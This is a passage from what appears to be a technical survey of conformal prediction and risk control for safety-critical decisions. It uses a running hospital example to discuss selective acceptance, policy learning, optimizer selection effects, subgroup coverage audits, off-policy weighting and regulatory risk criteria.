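A hospital that cares about breaches can calibrate on breaches instead of interval misses. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, rank cases by any risk score fixed in advance. For a yes-or-no loss such as a breach, their rule accepts a new patient if

(1 + number of breaches among calibration patients with an equal or lower risk score) / (n+1) ≤ α.

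This rule limits the share of all arrivals who are accepted and then exceed the 30-day limit. With the predicted stay as the score and α = 0.10, the hospital in the example could accept about 54 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent under the interval gate, but nearly one in five of those accepted would exceed the limit. The interval gate accepts fewer patients because it also guards against misses where the patient's stay is within the limit.

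Bai and Jin have a second procedure, which limits the average loss per accepted case in a batch. In the example, a limit of 10 percent would let the hospital accept about a quarter of the patients in a large batch. They recommend the first criterion when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and the second when only low-risk cases should go ahead. The second gives no extra protection if the hospital assesses patients one at a time, because the average for a batch of one is the patient's loss if accepted and zero otherwise, which is what the first criterion limits.

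The breach rate among accepted patients is harder to control because its denominator, the number of patients accepted, also varies by chance. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that ordinary conformal risk control avoids this problem by limiting the average loss over all cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets one threshold for accepting cases and another for the size of the accepted cases' prediction sets.

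### Conformal policy learning

A stay below 30 days can still be longer than it would have been under the old treatment. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, define harm as a worse outcome with treatment than the same person would have had without it. Their basic method uses a randomized experiment with a yes-or-no outcome. It trains the outcome models on part of the data and uses the rest for calibration.

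Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. The method therefore counts a calibration case as possible harm if the person received the treatment and did badly, or did not receive it and did well. Anyone whom the treatment would harm falls into one of these categories, whichever arm of the experiment they were in. For each kind of person, the method calibrates on the arm that gives the lower estimate of possible harm. In an experiment with equal chances of treatment, it then computes

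p = (1 + number of possible harms with an equal or lower risk score) / (1 + number of calibration cases)

and treats the new person if p ≤ α. One version of the score ranks people by their predicted benefit relative to the highest harm rate compatible with the data.

The probability that the method treats a person and the treatment harms them is at most α, at any sample size and even if the outcome models are wrong. This probability averages over the labeled data and over all arrivals, including those who go untreated, so treating a random 2.5 percent of people would meet a 2.5 percent target even if the treatment harmed all of them.

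Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterward, and the harm target was 2.5 percent. The method selected 605 of the 667 test participants (91 percent) for treatment. The estimated upper limit on harm was 2.5 percent of all participants, compared with 3.9 percent if everyone had been treated. Both estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so this is weak evidence of a reduction. The estimated success rate was 25 percent, compared with 27 percent if everyone had been treated and 10 percent if nobody had. Because most participants were treated, the corresponding harm figure among the treated was only slightly higher, at about 2.7 percent.

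Hospital logs don't come from a randomized experiment, so the method has to estimate the chance of treatment. The guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if either that estimate or the outcome models converge to the truth. Jin and Egami also describe a version for subgroups, which calibrates on data from the person's own group.

### Searching for the best-looking decision

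A gate filters patients who would have arrived anyway, so the bound's misses among the patients it lets through can't outnumber its misses among all arrivals. A search over decisions can exceed that number because it chooses which predictions to rely on.

Suppose the hospital considers ten dosing plans for each patient and picks the one with the lowest upper bound. The plans are equally good, and the model's errors for them are independent, with the same standard deviations as before. Each plan's bound fails 10 percent of the time, but the chosen plan's bound fails about 34 percent of the time, because the chosen plan is usually one whose stay the model underestimates. With 100 plans, the chosen plan's bound fails about 60 percent of the time. Calibrating each plan's bound better would not help, since each bound, taken on its own, already fails at the intended rate.

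*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) proposes policy-coupled coverage, which requires the prediction set for the chosen action to contain that action's outcome. A crude way to achieve this with ten plans is to calibrate each plan's interval at 99 percent. By the union bound, the chosen plan's outcome then falls outside its interval at most 10 percent of the time, but the margin grows from 6.4 to 11.6 days.

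*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) instead limits how strongly the choice depends on the data. It measures this dependence with two numbers, η and τ, and calibrates every set at level 1 − (α − τ)e^(−η). With η = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, calibrating each plan's set at 94.5 percent is enough for 90 percent coverage after the choice.

### Decisions returned by an optimizer

An optimizer may search a continuous range of decisions. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. In each, a model predicted whether a design met a requirement, such as a minimum water pressure at every junction. The researchers calibrated a 90 percent safety margin on random designs. An optimizer then looked for the cheapest design that the model predicted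 would meet the requirement with the margin included, and a simulator checked whether it did.

In one reactor run, the margin covered 94.0 percent of 800 random designs, but 97 of the 200 designs the optimizer returned violated the requirement, compared with 106 without the margin. Over five runs per system, the margin lowered the average violation rate from 48.8 to 48.5 percent for the reactor, from 36.6 to 35.2 percent for the plant and from 50.7 to 48.5 percent for the water network. Violations increased slightly in six of the 15 runs.

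A separate experiment on the reactor and the plant tested whether the optimizer was responsible. Coverage of random designs was between 89.5 and 99 percent in all 30 runs. Coverage of returned designs fell below 90 percent in 26 runs, and in one it was 17 percent. Because optimizers tend to end up near the edge of the permitted region, where the margin might be poor for any design, Thind and colleagues also checked random designs equally close to the edge. In almost every run where they found such designs, these designs had coverage 12 to 70 percentage points higher than the returned ones. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a safe design, coverage of its decisions rose to 100 percent in 28 of the 30 runs.

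They also prove that an interval can have exact coverage for random designs and any violation rate, from zero to 100 percent, among the designs the optimizer returns. In their example, a design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and their total may not exceed 1. The model ignores u and predicts the total as v, so its error is u. A margin of about 0.9 covers 90 percent of random designs, so the optimizer can raise v to 0.1. If the costs favor u = 1, it returns a design whose total is 1.1, above the limit. The violation rate is therefore the share of cost functions that favor u = 1, however large the calibration sample.

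Importance weights can't correct this when the optimizer stops exactly where the prediction plus margin reaches the limit. Under the paper's continuity assumption, random designs almost never lie on that boundary, so the ratio between the two distributions doesn't exist. Importance weighting is easier in the hospital's case if both policies assign known, positive probabilities to the same doses.

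The remedy, selected-risk calibration, tests the decisions that the optimizer returns:

1. Adjust several candidate margins until their returned decisions cost about the same on average.
2. Compare the candidates on 300 optimization problems and keep the one with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, solve 300 new problems with it, and check every returned decision in the simulator.
4. Certify the margin for a violation rate of at most 12 percent if no more than 19 of the 300 decisions violate the requirement.

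The threshold is well below 36, which is 12 percent of 300, because Thind and colleagues tested 40 margins. With probability at least 95 percent, every margin they certified has a true violation rate of at most 12 percent. They checked 22 certified margins on 200 further problems each, and the highest violation rate was 5 percent. The eight rejected margins they checked had rates between 13 and 20 percent.

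With five candidates, each certificate took 1,800 simulator runs, and a hospital can't test treatments on patients that freely. The guarantee holds for the optimizer and margin that were tested, but it averages over the optimization problems. The problems came in equal numbers from five families, so an overall rate of 12 percent could in principle mean 60 percent in one family and none in the others.

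### Conformal policy control

A hospital with one policy in use and several candidates might estimate each candidate's risk from the logs and deploy the most ambitious one that appears safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that this choice favors candidates whose risk has been underestimated. Their method includes the choice in the calibration.

It requires a safe policy π₀ whose average loss is already at most α, an optimized policy π₁, and calibration data with losses between 0 and B. It mixes the policies by capping how much likelier an action may become:

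π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π₁(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

In the earlier example with drugs A and B, the formula reproduces the doctors' policy at β = 0.625. At β = 1.5, it raises the probability of drug B from 0.2 to 0.375, and at β = 2.5 and above, it reproduces the new rule.

The algorithm starts with a small β and gradually raises it. At each step, it reweights the calibration losses to estimate the risk of π_β, and adds the largest possible loss, B, with the largest weight a new episode could have. It stops when this estimate first exceeds α and uses the last β that passed, because a larger β tested after a failure could pass only by luck.

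With exact weights, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one episode replaces another. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5 percent. Exact weights are too expensive to compute when the policy changes repeatedly, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

In the most demanding experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem resembling protein design. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80 percent without control, but Prinster and colleagues could set it through α when they applied their method. Tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In a second experiment, on choosing training data for three prediction tasks, the method kept the risk at its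 20 percent target. Both tolerances are much looser than a hospital would accept for serious harm.

Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee holds on average over contexts and calibration data, so it suits a decision about deploying a policy across a population better than a decision about one person.

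## How to measure coverage by state and group before deployment

Before a hospital relies on the intervals, it can check whether they miss the return more often for some kinds of patients than for others. It needs audit episodes, which are logged episodes that it didn't use to fit the model or set the cutoff. It can't use the calibration episodes, because it chose the cutoff to cover about 90 percent of them. For each audit episode, the hospital computes the interval and records whether the return falls inside.

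Data usually contain a single outcome per state, as Chen and Li point out, so we can't estimate any one patient's miss probability from these records. Every check therefore pools episodes from different patients, and what it can find depends on which patients are pooled. We first assume that the policy stays the same.

### Counting misses in named groups

The simplest statistic is the share of misses in a group chosen beforehand. If episodes are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact confidence interval for the miss rate at any sample size. Its one-sided 95 percent upper limit is the miss rate at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing as few misses as were observed, or fewer.

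If the true miss rate is 10 percent, the chance of seeing no miss is 5.2 percent in 28 episodes and 4.7 percent in 29. The hospital therefore needs 29 episodes without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. If it tests 20 groups and wants 95 percent confidence that it clears none of them wrongly, it can divide the 5 percent chance of error equally among them, which allows 0.25 percent per test. Each group then needs 57 episodes without a miss.

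Few groups will pass such a test, even if the interval works well. A group with a true miss rate of 5 percent has no misses in 29 episodes only 23 percent of the time. With 200 episodes, the hospital can accept up to 12 misses, and the same group passes about 80 percent of the time. But a group with exactly the intended miss rate of 10 percent will nearly always fail, however large the sample. For a 90 percent interval, it makes more sense to rule out a higher rate, such as 20 percent. The hospital can do this with 100 episodes and at most 13 misses, and a group with a true rate of 10 percent passes 88 percent of the time.

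Detecting a group with a high miss rate takes less data. In the running example, unstable patients have a true miss rate of 43 percent, so the hospital should expect about 12 misses among 29 of them. With 12 misses, the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is 24 to 61 percent, far above the 10 percent target.

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) separates two sources of error in measured group coverage: the calibration cutoff and the group's test sample. Once the hospital has fixed its cutoff, only the test sample adds error to the measured coverage of that cutoff, but this sample is often small. Several groups in the Alzheimer's audit had only 40 to 100 visits, and *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical prediction models, attributes its imprecise subgroup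 estimates to small numbers of patients and events.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups have 50 episodes each and true coverage is 90 percent in all of them, the lowest measured coverage will be about 81 percent on average. A group can pass even when a subgroup inside it fails.

### Sorting by predicted spread or distance from the data

The hospital may not know which group to check, so it can instead sort the audit episodes by σ̂(x), the model's estimate of how much hospital stays vary, and compare miss rates between fifths. If σ̂ is larger for unstable patients, the top fifth will have a miss rate of about 43 percent. Sorting by each record's distance from the nearest training records can show whether misses are more common for patients with few similar cases in the training data.

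Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that a classifier's miss rates varied with its confidence and with its deviation from the best possible classifier, which they estimate with a "trust score". The confidence and trust score are both available before the outcome is known, so a hospital could use similar measures at admission.

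Sorting by interval width is less reliable. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, note that the absolute-error score gives everyone the same width, so width can't reveal any difference in coverage. Sorting by σ̂ has a similar weakness when σ̂ is wrong. If the model mistakes unstable patients for stable ones, sorting by σ̂ groups them with patients whose intervals are too wide, and the group's average coverage may look fine.

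### Searching for the worst slab

A search can look for groups that nobody has named. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, introduced worst-slab coverage. A slab is the set of initial states with

a ≤ v·x ≤ b,

where v·x is a weighted sum of the measurements in the record, much like a clinical risk score. The method draws 1,000 random directions v. For each, it tries every range from a to b that contains at least a share δ of the episodes, and it reports the lowest coverage it finds.

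The lowest of many noisy coverage estimates tends to fall below the true coverage, even if the interval covers every group at the intended rate. Braun and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which the spread of the outcome depended on one of eight features. They compared a constant-width conformal interval, whose coverage was off by 9.8 percentage points on average, with an ideal interval that had 90 percent coverage everywhere. The table gives the results for 1,500 test points.

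| Diagnostic | Constant-width interval | Ideal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coverage in any cluster of similar records | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Average coverage gap across clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Classifier-based estimate of the average gap | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

Worst-slab coverage suggests a serious problem in both cases. Clustering detects almost no problem in either, because seven of the eight features are irrelevant and the clusters mix well-covered and badly covered points. The false alarm from the slab search gets worse with more features, and it was still present with 50,000 test points.

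The remedy is to search for the slab in one part of the audit data and measure its coverage in another. *TabReliBench* (2026) uses half of the data for each. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2024) uses a quarter for the search and the rest for the measurement. Because the second part played no role in choosing the slab, the exact binomial interval is valid there. If 1,500 episodes are split in half and the slab contains a tenth of them, about 75 episodes are available to measure its coverage.

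Good coverage on the fresh data is evidence only about the slab that the search picked, which may not be the worst one. Some groups with poor coverage also don't fit into a single slab. In the simulation by Braun and colleagues, outcomes vary most at both ends of the important feature, and a narrow slab along that feature can't contain both ends.

### Training a classifier to predict misses

Braun and colleagues treat the audit as a prediction problem. If coverage is 90 percent at every initial state, no classifier can use the record to predict misses better than by assigning everyone a 10 percent chance of a miss. A classifier that does better is evidence of uneven coverage.

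The recommended statistic uses only whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below 90 percent. After a prediction above 90 percent, an episode scores +0.1 if the interval contains the return and −0.9 if it misses. After a prediction below 90 percent, the signs reverse. The statistic is the average score over all episodes. If true coverage is 90 percent everywhere, its expected value is zero whatever the classifier predicts, since 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the classifier always predicts the correct side of 90 percent, the expected value is the average absolute gap between true coverage and 90 percent, and no classifier can have a higher one. For the stable and unstable patients, the average gap is 0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 33.0, or 13.2 percentage points.

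Cross-validation prevents the kind of overfitting that makes the slab search unreliable. It divides the audit episodes into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The statistic also splits into over-coverage and under-coverage, so the hospital can distinguish needlessly wide intervals from dangerous misses.

The main risk is that a weak classifier misses a problem. On eight large data sets, clustering recovered on average 34 percent of the largest gap that any classifier found. LightGBM, a fast gradient-boosting program, recovered 69 percent, and the best model recovered 73 percent. Small groups are hard to find with any classifier. With 1,500 episodes, the statistic has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, while a group with 1 percent of the patients and 40 percent coverage adds only half a point to it.

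In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train a classifier, but they adjust its output to match observed frequencies and average the distance between predicted coverage and 90 percent. Noise in the predictions therefore counts as uneven coverage, even if true coverage is the same for everyone. They suggest using at least about 800 observations and warn that a classifier can be too simple, as logistic regression was in one simulation with nonlinear patterns, where it ranked prediction methods badly.

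On hourly bicycle rentals, the method showed that a constant-width interval had close to 90 percent coverage overall but too little during commuting hours. Conformalized quantile regression reduced this shortfall. Across nine data sets, average predicted coverage was usually within a percentage point of average observed coverage. This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because a classifier that predicted 90 percent for every case would also match the observed average.

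A hospital may care more about its worst-covered patients than about an average gap. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate the average loss in the worst subpopulation above a chosen size. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is the miss rate among, for example, the fifth of patients with the highest miss probability. They fit a model of the loss on one part of the data and estimate the worst case on another, correcting for the model's errors.

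One can also calculate how small a group can be before its worst-case loss exceeds a limit. In the running example, the miss rate is at most 20 percent in every group with at least 45 percent of the patients, but not in every smaller group.

The hospital can do the same by training a classifier on 200 of its 400 audit episodes and using it to flag the riskiest fifth of the other 200. If the classifier identifies the unstable patients, about 17 of the 40 flagged intervals will miss, which gives an exact confidence interval of 27 to 59 percent for the miss rate. If the classifier has only fit noise, about four should miss.

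### What an audit can't certify

An audit can find groups with poor coverage, but it can't show that coverage is adequate for every initial state. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome given a record. Here the outcome is whether the prediction interval misses the return. Suppose the hospital wants a 95 percent confidence interval for each patient's miss probability, valid for every distribution. Even if the true probability is 10 percent for everyone, these confidence intervals must have an average length of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 when no single record has positive probability, however much audit data the hospital collects.

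If no record appears twice, an audit cannot distinguish a 10 percent miss probability for every record from a case where a tenth of the records always miss and the rest never do. This limit is the audit's counterpart to the theorem that no assumption-free method can guarantee 90 percent coverage in every initial state. Barber's requirement is fairly weak, since the confidence intervals need to be right only on average over patients. An assumption such as smoothness can shorten these confidence intervals, as it can prediction intervals.

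### Auditing a policy that nobody has followed

A new policy has no episodes to audit. Misses in the doctors' logs may say little about it, as in the earlier example where coverage for drug B was 96 percent in the logs and 57 percent under the new rule. The hospital can instead estimate the miss rate in group g with importance weights:

m̂_g = Σ w_i z_i / Σ w_i.

The sums run over the group's audit episodes, z_i is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the product of the action ratios in episode i. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends calculating the effective sample size as (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

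Suppose the ratios at different steps are independent with the same distribution, and the squared ratio averages 1.3. Over ten steps, the mean squared weight is 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, so 1,000 episodes have an effective size of about 73. The effective size is about 15 for a group with a fifth of the patients and less than four for a group with 5 percent. The hospital would need about 8,000 logged episodes to reach an effective size of 29 in the smaller group.

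Even that wouldn't justify the rule of 29 episodes without a miss, because weighted misses don't follow a binomial distribution and one heavily weighted episode can change the result. The formula can also give a reassuring result when the most important episodes are missing from the log. If groups depend only on the initial state, exact weights should average about 1 in each group, so a much lower average is a warning that such episodes may be missing. Chen and colleagues note that reweighting can't create a kind of episode the log lacks altogether. For single decisions with known action probabilities, the rejection sampling of Wan and colleagues avoids the problem with weighted misses, since the retained episodes are unweighted and the exact binomial interval applies.

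The same problem arises in real treatment logs. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated policies that choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. They note that when the ratios are multiplied over a whole stay, a few patients can end up with most of the weight. By combining the weights with a model of outcomes, they still estimate a better average outcome than the doctors', with a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. That estimate depends partly on the model and isn't direct evidence about miss rates in groups. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that extreme weights can also make a poorly represented group look as if it would benefit greatly.

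A hospital can use a simulator to run the new policy many times from the same initial state. With a thousand simulated stays, it can measure the coverage for one record to within about 2 percentage points, which it can't do from any log. But this is coverage for simulated patients. If the simulator gives unstable patients a standard deviation of 2.5 days when the true value is 3, an interval with 90 percent coverage in the simulator has only 83 percent coverage for real unstable patients.

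The hospital can run the doctors' policy in the simulator and compare each group's miss rate there with its miss rate in the logs. This tests the simulator only on treatments the doctors gave. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that estimates of subgroup performance had smaller worst-case errors with synthetic test data than with real test data, but it measured the accuracy of predictive models, not the returns of policies.

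Only a trial produces real episodes under the new policy, but logs and simulations can help researchers decide whom to enroll first. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a registry with 129,000 stroke patients, found no overall improvement from its learned policy after correcting for confounding. It used the remaining differences between subgroups only to propose which patients a prospective trial should study.

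In a staged trial, the hospital fixes the policy, the interval and the groups, starts with a few closely watched patients, and enrolls more only if the results allow it. If it enrolls patients as they arrive, it needs about 580 to get 29 from a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, and about 1,140 to get 57. Enrolling a larger share of patients from small groups saves time and doesn't bias the miss rates within those groups, but the hospital must then reweight the groups to estimate the overall miss rate.

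Early stages are better for detecting groups with too many misses than for confirming that a group has adequate coverage. Suppose the hospital stops enrolling a group if at least four of its first ten intervals miss. The chance of stopping would be about 69 percent for the unstable patients, but only about 1 percent for a group with the intended 10 percent miss rate. The hospital also needs a separate rule for breaches, because a patient can be harmed even when the return falls inside the interval.

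Checking the data more than once also requires a correction. If the hospital plans four checks and any of them can clear a group, it can allow each check a 1.25 percent chance of error. The first check then requires 42 episodes without a miss to clear the group, instead of 29. If the hospital recalibrates the interval on the trial episodes, it must audit the new interval on later patients.

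## Which safety claims a marginal interval can support

After calibrating and auditing its intervals, the hospital has to decide what to tell doctors, patients and regulators about them. "The interval is 90 percent reliable" could mean any of the claims in this table, where p is a group's share of all patients. A marginal interval supports only the first claim.

| Claim | Guarantee it needs | Assumptions | Does a marginal interval supply it? |
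|---|---|---|---|
| Across all patients, at most 10% of intervals miss on average | Marginal coverage | Old and new episodes are exchangeable, or the importance weights are exact | Yes |
| The rule we built misses at most 10% of future patients | Calibration-conditional coverage | Independent episodes and an accepted chance of failure | No, close to half of all calibration samples fall short |
| Each named group has 90% coverage | Group-conditional coverage | Groups fixed in advance and known at admission, with enough episodes in each | No, a group's miss rate can reach 10%/p |
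| This patient has 90% coverage | Conditional coverage at one record | Many earlier episodes with that record, smoothness, or a correct model | No |
| Every possible patient has 90% coverage | Conditional coverage at all records | Smoothness or a correct model, which the logs can't confirm | No, and no assumption-free method can do it with useful intervals |
| No stay will exceed 30 days | A hard limit on the return | A physical or organizational cap | No |
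| Stays exceed their bounds by little on average | Conformal risk control | A capped loss that never grows with more caution | No, it counts misses and ignores their size |
| Coverage is still 90% at another hospital | Coverage under the new distribution | Known weights for the change, or fresh calibration data | No |
| No group fares worse than before | A comparison of harm in each group under both policies | A trial or reliable off-policy estimates | No |

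The first claim holds even if misses come in clusters, because the expected number of misses among 1,000 patients is the sum of their individual miss probabilities. The actual number can be much higher, especially when the calibration sample is small.

No coverage level below 100 percent can support the worst-case claim. The hospital could instead support it with a rule that moves every patient to a rehabilitation clinic by day 30, which limits the stay whatever the model predicts.

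### Pooled losses and risk-averse decisions

A marginal guarantee suits someone who bears all the losses. Suppose the hospital pays 500 euros to rearrange its beds each time a stay exceeds its upper bound. For 1,000 patients, the expected cost is at most 50,000 euros, whichever patients the misses fall on. If the cost rises with each extra day, the guarantee doesn't limit the expected cost, and the hospital needs risk control. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, use conformal sets around demand forecasts to plan an online grocer's inventory over several periods, and report better reliability and lower operating costs. The grocer also bears all the losses, from shortages and surpluses in every period, so it has little reason to demand 90 percent coverage for each product.

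Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, give a more general defense. Their decision-maker sees a record x, takes an action a(x), and wants a certificate ν(x), a level of utility that the result will reach with high probability:

P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Among all pairs of actions and certificates that meet this condition, the decision-maker wants the highest average certificate. In finance, such a certificate is called the value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker knows only a prediction set with marginal coverage, and α is below one half, max-min is the best rule against the least favorable distribution compatible with the coverage guarantee. Max-min chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. They also prove that using max-min with well-designed sets achieves as high an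 average certificate as any policy that uses the full distribution, so this kind of risk-averse agent loses nothing when the forecast is reduced to a set.

The algorithm keeps the coverage guarantee at every sample size, with any predictive model. In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave higher utility at each risk level than the other methods tested.

But the optimum spreads coverage unevenly. Each record x receives the coverage t that maximizes θ(x,t) + βt, where θ(x,t) is the highest utility the decision-maker can certify for x with probability t. The constant β is the same for every record and is set so that average coverage is 1 − α. Patients for whom a useful certificate requires little coverage can therefore receive little coverage.

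Suppose 98 percent of stable patients and 60 percent of unstable patients tolerate a new drug. It has a utility of 100 for those who tolerate it and 0 for the others, while the old drug has a utility of 70 for everyone. As before, 80 percent of patients are stable. If the hospital gives everyone the new drug and certifies a utility of 100, the certificate fails for 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 percent of patients. This policy is optimal because the failure rate is within the permitted 10 percent and no certificate can be higher than 100. But the new drug fails 40 percent of unstable patients and gives them an average utility of 60, while the old drug would give each of them 70.

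Nothing would change if the 40 percent died, because the condition counts failures regardless of severity. Kiyani and colleagues say their theory allows a separate condition for each group. With those conditions, unstable patients would get the old drug, and the average certificate would fall from 100 to 94.

Their result is therefore a strong justification of marginal coverage for someone who wants to limit failures across all patients, but it doesn't show that patients should share this aim. The hospital can offset one long stay against nine short ones, but the patient who stays too long doesn't benefit from the other nine. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) raises the same objection to classical risk management, which can move risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. It borrows Hansson's questions about how far the people exposed to a risk are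 also the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it.

The framework also assumes that the action doesn't change the outcome Y, such as whether a patient tolerates a drug. A policy's return depends on its actions, so applying the theorems to return intervals would take further work.

### Individual and societal risk

Safety regulators had to choose between averages and individual limits long before conformal prediction existed. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes an equity-based criterion, which gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, from a utility-based one, which weighs the benefits of a precaution against its cost. HSE objects that the utility-based criterion on its own sets no upper limit on anyone's risk, so its framework uses both. Above a certain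 level, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Below that level, those responsible must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE sets the upper limit for the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. It regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. These figures are guidelines without legal force, and the legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act. HSE still uses the framework for its own decisions but does not offer it as guidance to the businesses it regulates. In 2025, HSE said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

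To apply an individual limit, HSE usually assesses a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, because assessing every exposed person separately would take too many resources. It constructs at least one hypothetical person for each exposed population. The closest equivalent for intervals is group-conditional coverage, with groups chosen so that the patients at greatest risk have their own group. This is less demanding than conditional coverage for every patient, which no assumption-free method can usefully provide.

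HSE's discussion of gas accidents shows why the choice of group matters. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas across the British population was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords skipped the annual safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a higher risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

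HSE's framework also covers societal risk, including the risk that many people die at once. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A marginal guarantee does not distinguish between scattered failures and simultaneous ones. An upper bound on length of stay has 90 percent coverage whether it fails for ten of 100 patients every day or for all 100 patients on one day in ten, when the ward may run out of beds.

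Failures of this second kind are plausible when one program makes every decision. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen warn that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes among automated cars before the company reverses it, because every car has the same computer driver.

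### When one miss in ten is too many

HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public is a thousand times lower than a 10 percent chance in a single yearly episode. A miss need not do any harm, so this gap doesn't show that a 90 percent interval is a thousand times too dangerous. The limits also concern risks from work activities, whereas a patient with a severe infection may die under any treatment. It is fairer to compare the limits with the risk that a new policy adds. But if the hospital has only a 90 percent bound below the level of severe harm, it can only rule out rates of severe harm above 10 percent.

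One could ask for a stricter bound. A finite conformal bound requires the rank of the cutoff to be no greater than the number of calibration episodes, so

(n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 99.99 percent bound (α = 0.0001) needs at least 9,999 calibration episodes. With fewer, the bound is infinite, and with exactly 9,999, the cutoff is the largest score in the sample. A bound that misses one patient in a million needs at least 999,999 episodes.

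Even with 9,999 episodes, the 99.99 percent guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples. If the cutoff is the largest of the 9,999 scores, the rule misses more than 1 patient in 10,000 for 37 percent of samples, and more than 2 in 10,000 for 14 percent. The hospital needs 29,956 independent episodes to be 95 percent confident that the rule misses at most 1 in 10,000. Promising 99.99 percent coverage to a group that makes up 1 percent of patients takes 9,999 episodes from that group, and the hospital needs about a million episodes in total to expect that many. After a policy change, a candidate return with an importance weight of 2.5 requires calibration weights that add up to about 25,000.

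Full conformal prediction doesn't lower the minimum, but it uses the same episodes for fitting and calibration, so the hospital wouldn't have to hold any back. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) reduce the computation needed to refit the model by first discarding unlikely image labels with a less demanding conformal method.

The stricter bound may also be too high to be useful. If one patient in the calibration sample stayed 90 days longer than predicted, everyone's upper bound is at least 90 days above the prediction. Claims about very rare harm therefore usually need support from outside the logs. HSE first expects businesses to follow recognized good practice, whatever the risk estimates are. For the hospital, this could mean a maximum dose that the policy can't exceed and daily kidney tests for every patient.

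### Moving risk onto a vulnerable group

Car makers and their critics have long argued over whether lowering average harm is enough. The usual test for an automated vehicle is a positive risk balance, which means it must cause no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions. Koopman and Widen regard this as necessary but insufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject a technology that reduces total harm while increasing it for an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one.

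Several reports support them. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report on automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls. A 2022 Law Commission report recommends against transferring risk to vulnerable groups. These recommendations are not law, and Koopman and Widen's own paper is an argument about what acceptable safety should mean. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the car industry's safety standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

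Kalra and Groves, whom Koopman and Widen cite as their main opponents, hold that waiting for a better system causes avoidable deaths and that even a 10 percent improvement on human drivers justifies deployment. The objection is serious because the people who would die during a delay matter as much as the children at the school bus. A rule that no group may fare worse would also block almost any deployment. With enough groups, some will have worse results by chance, and others will lose slightly while everyone else gains a lot.

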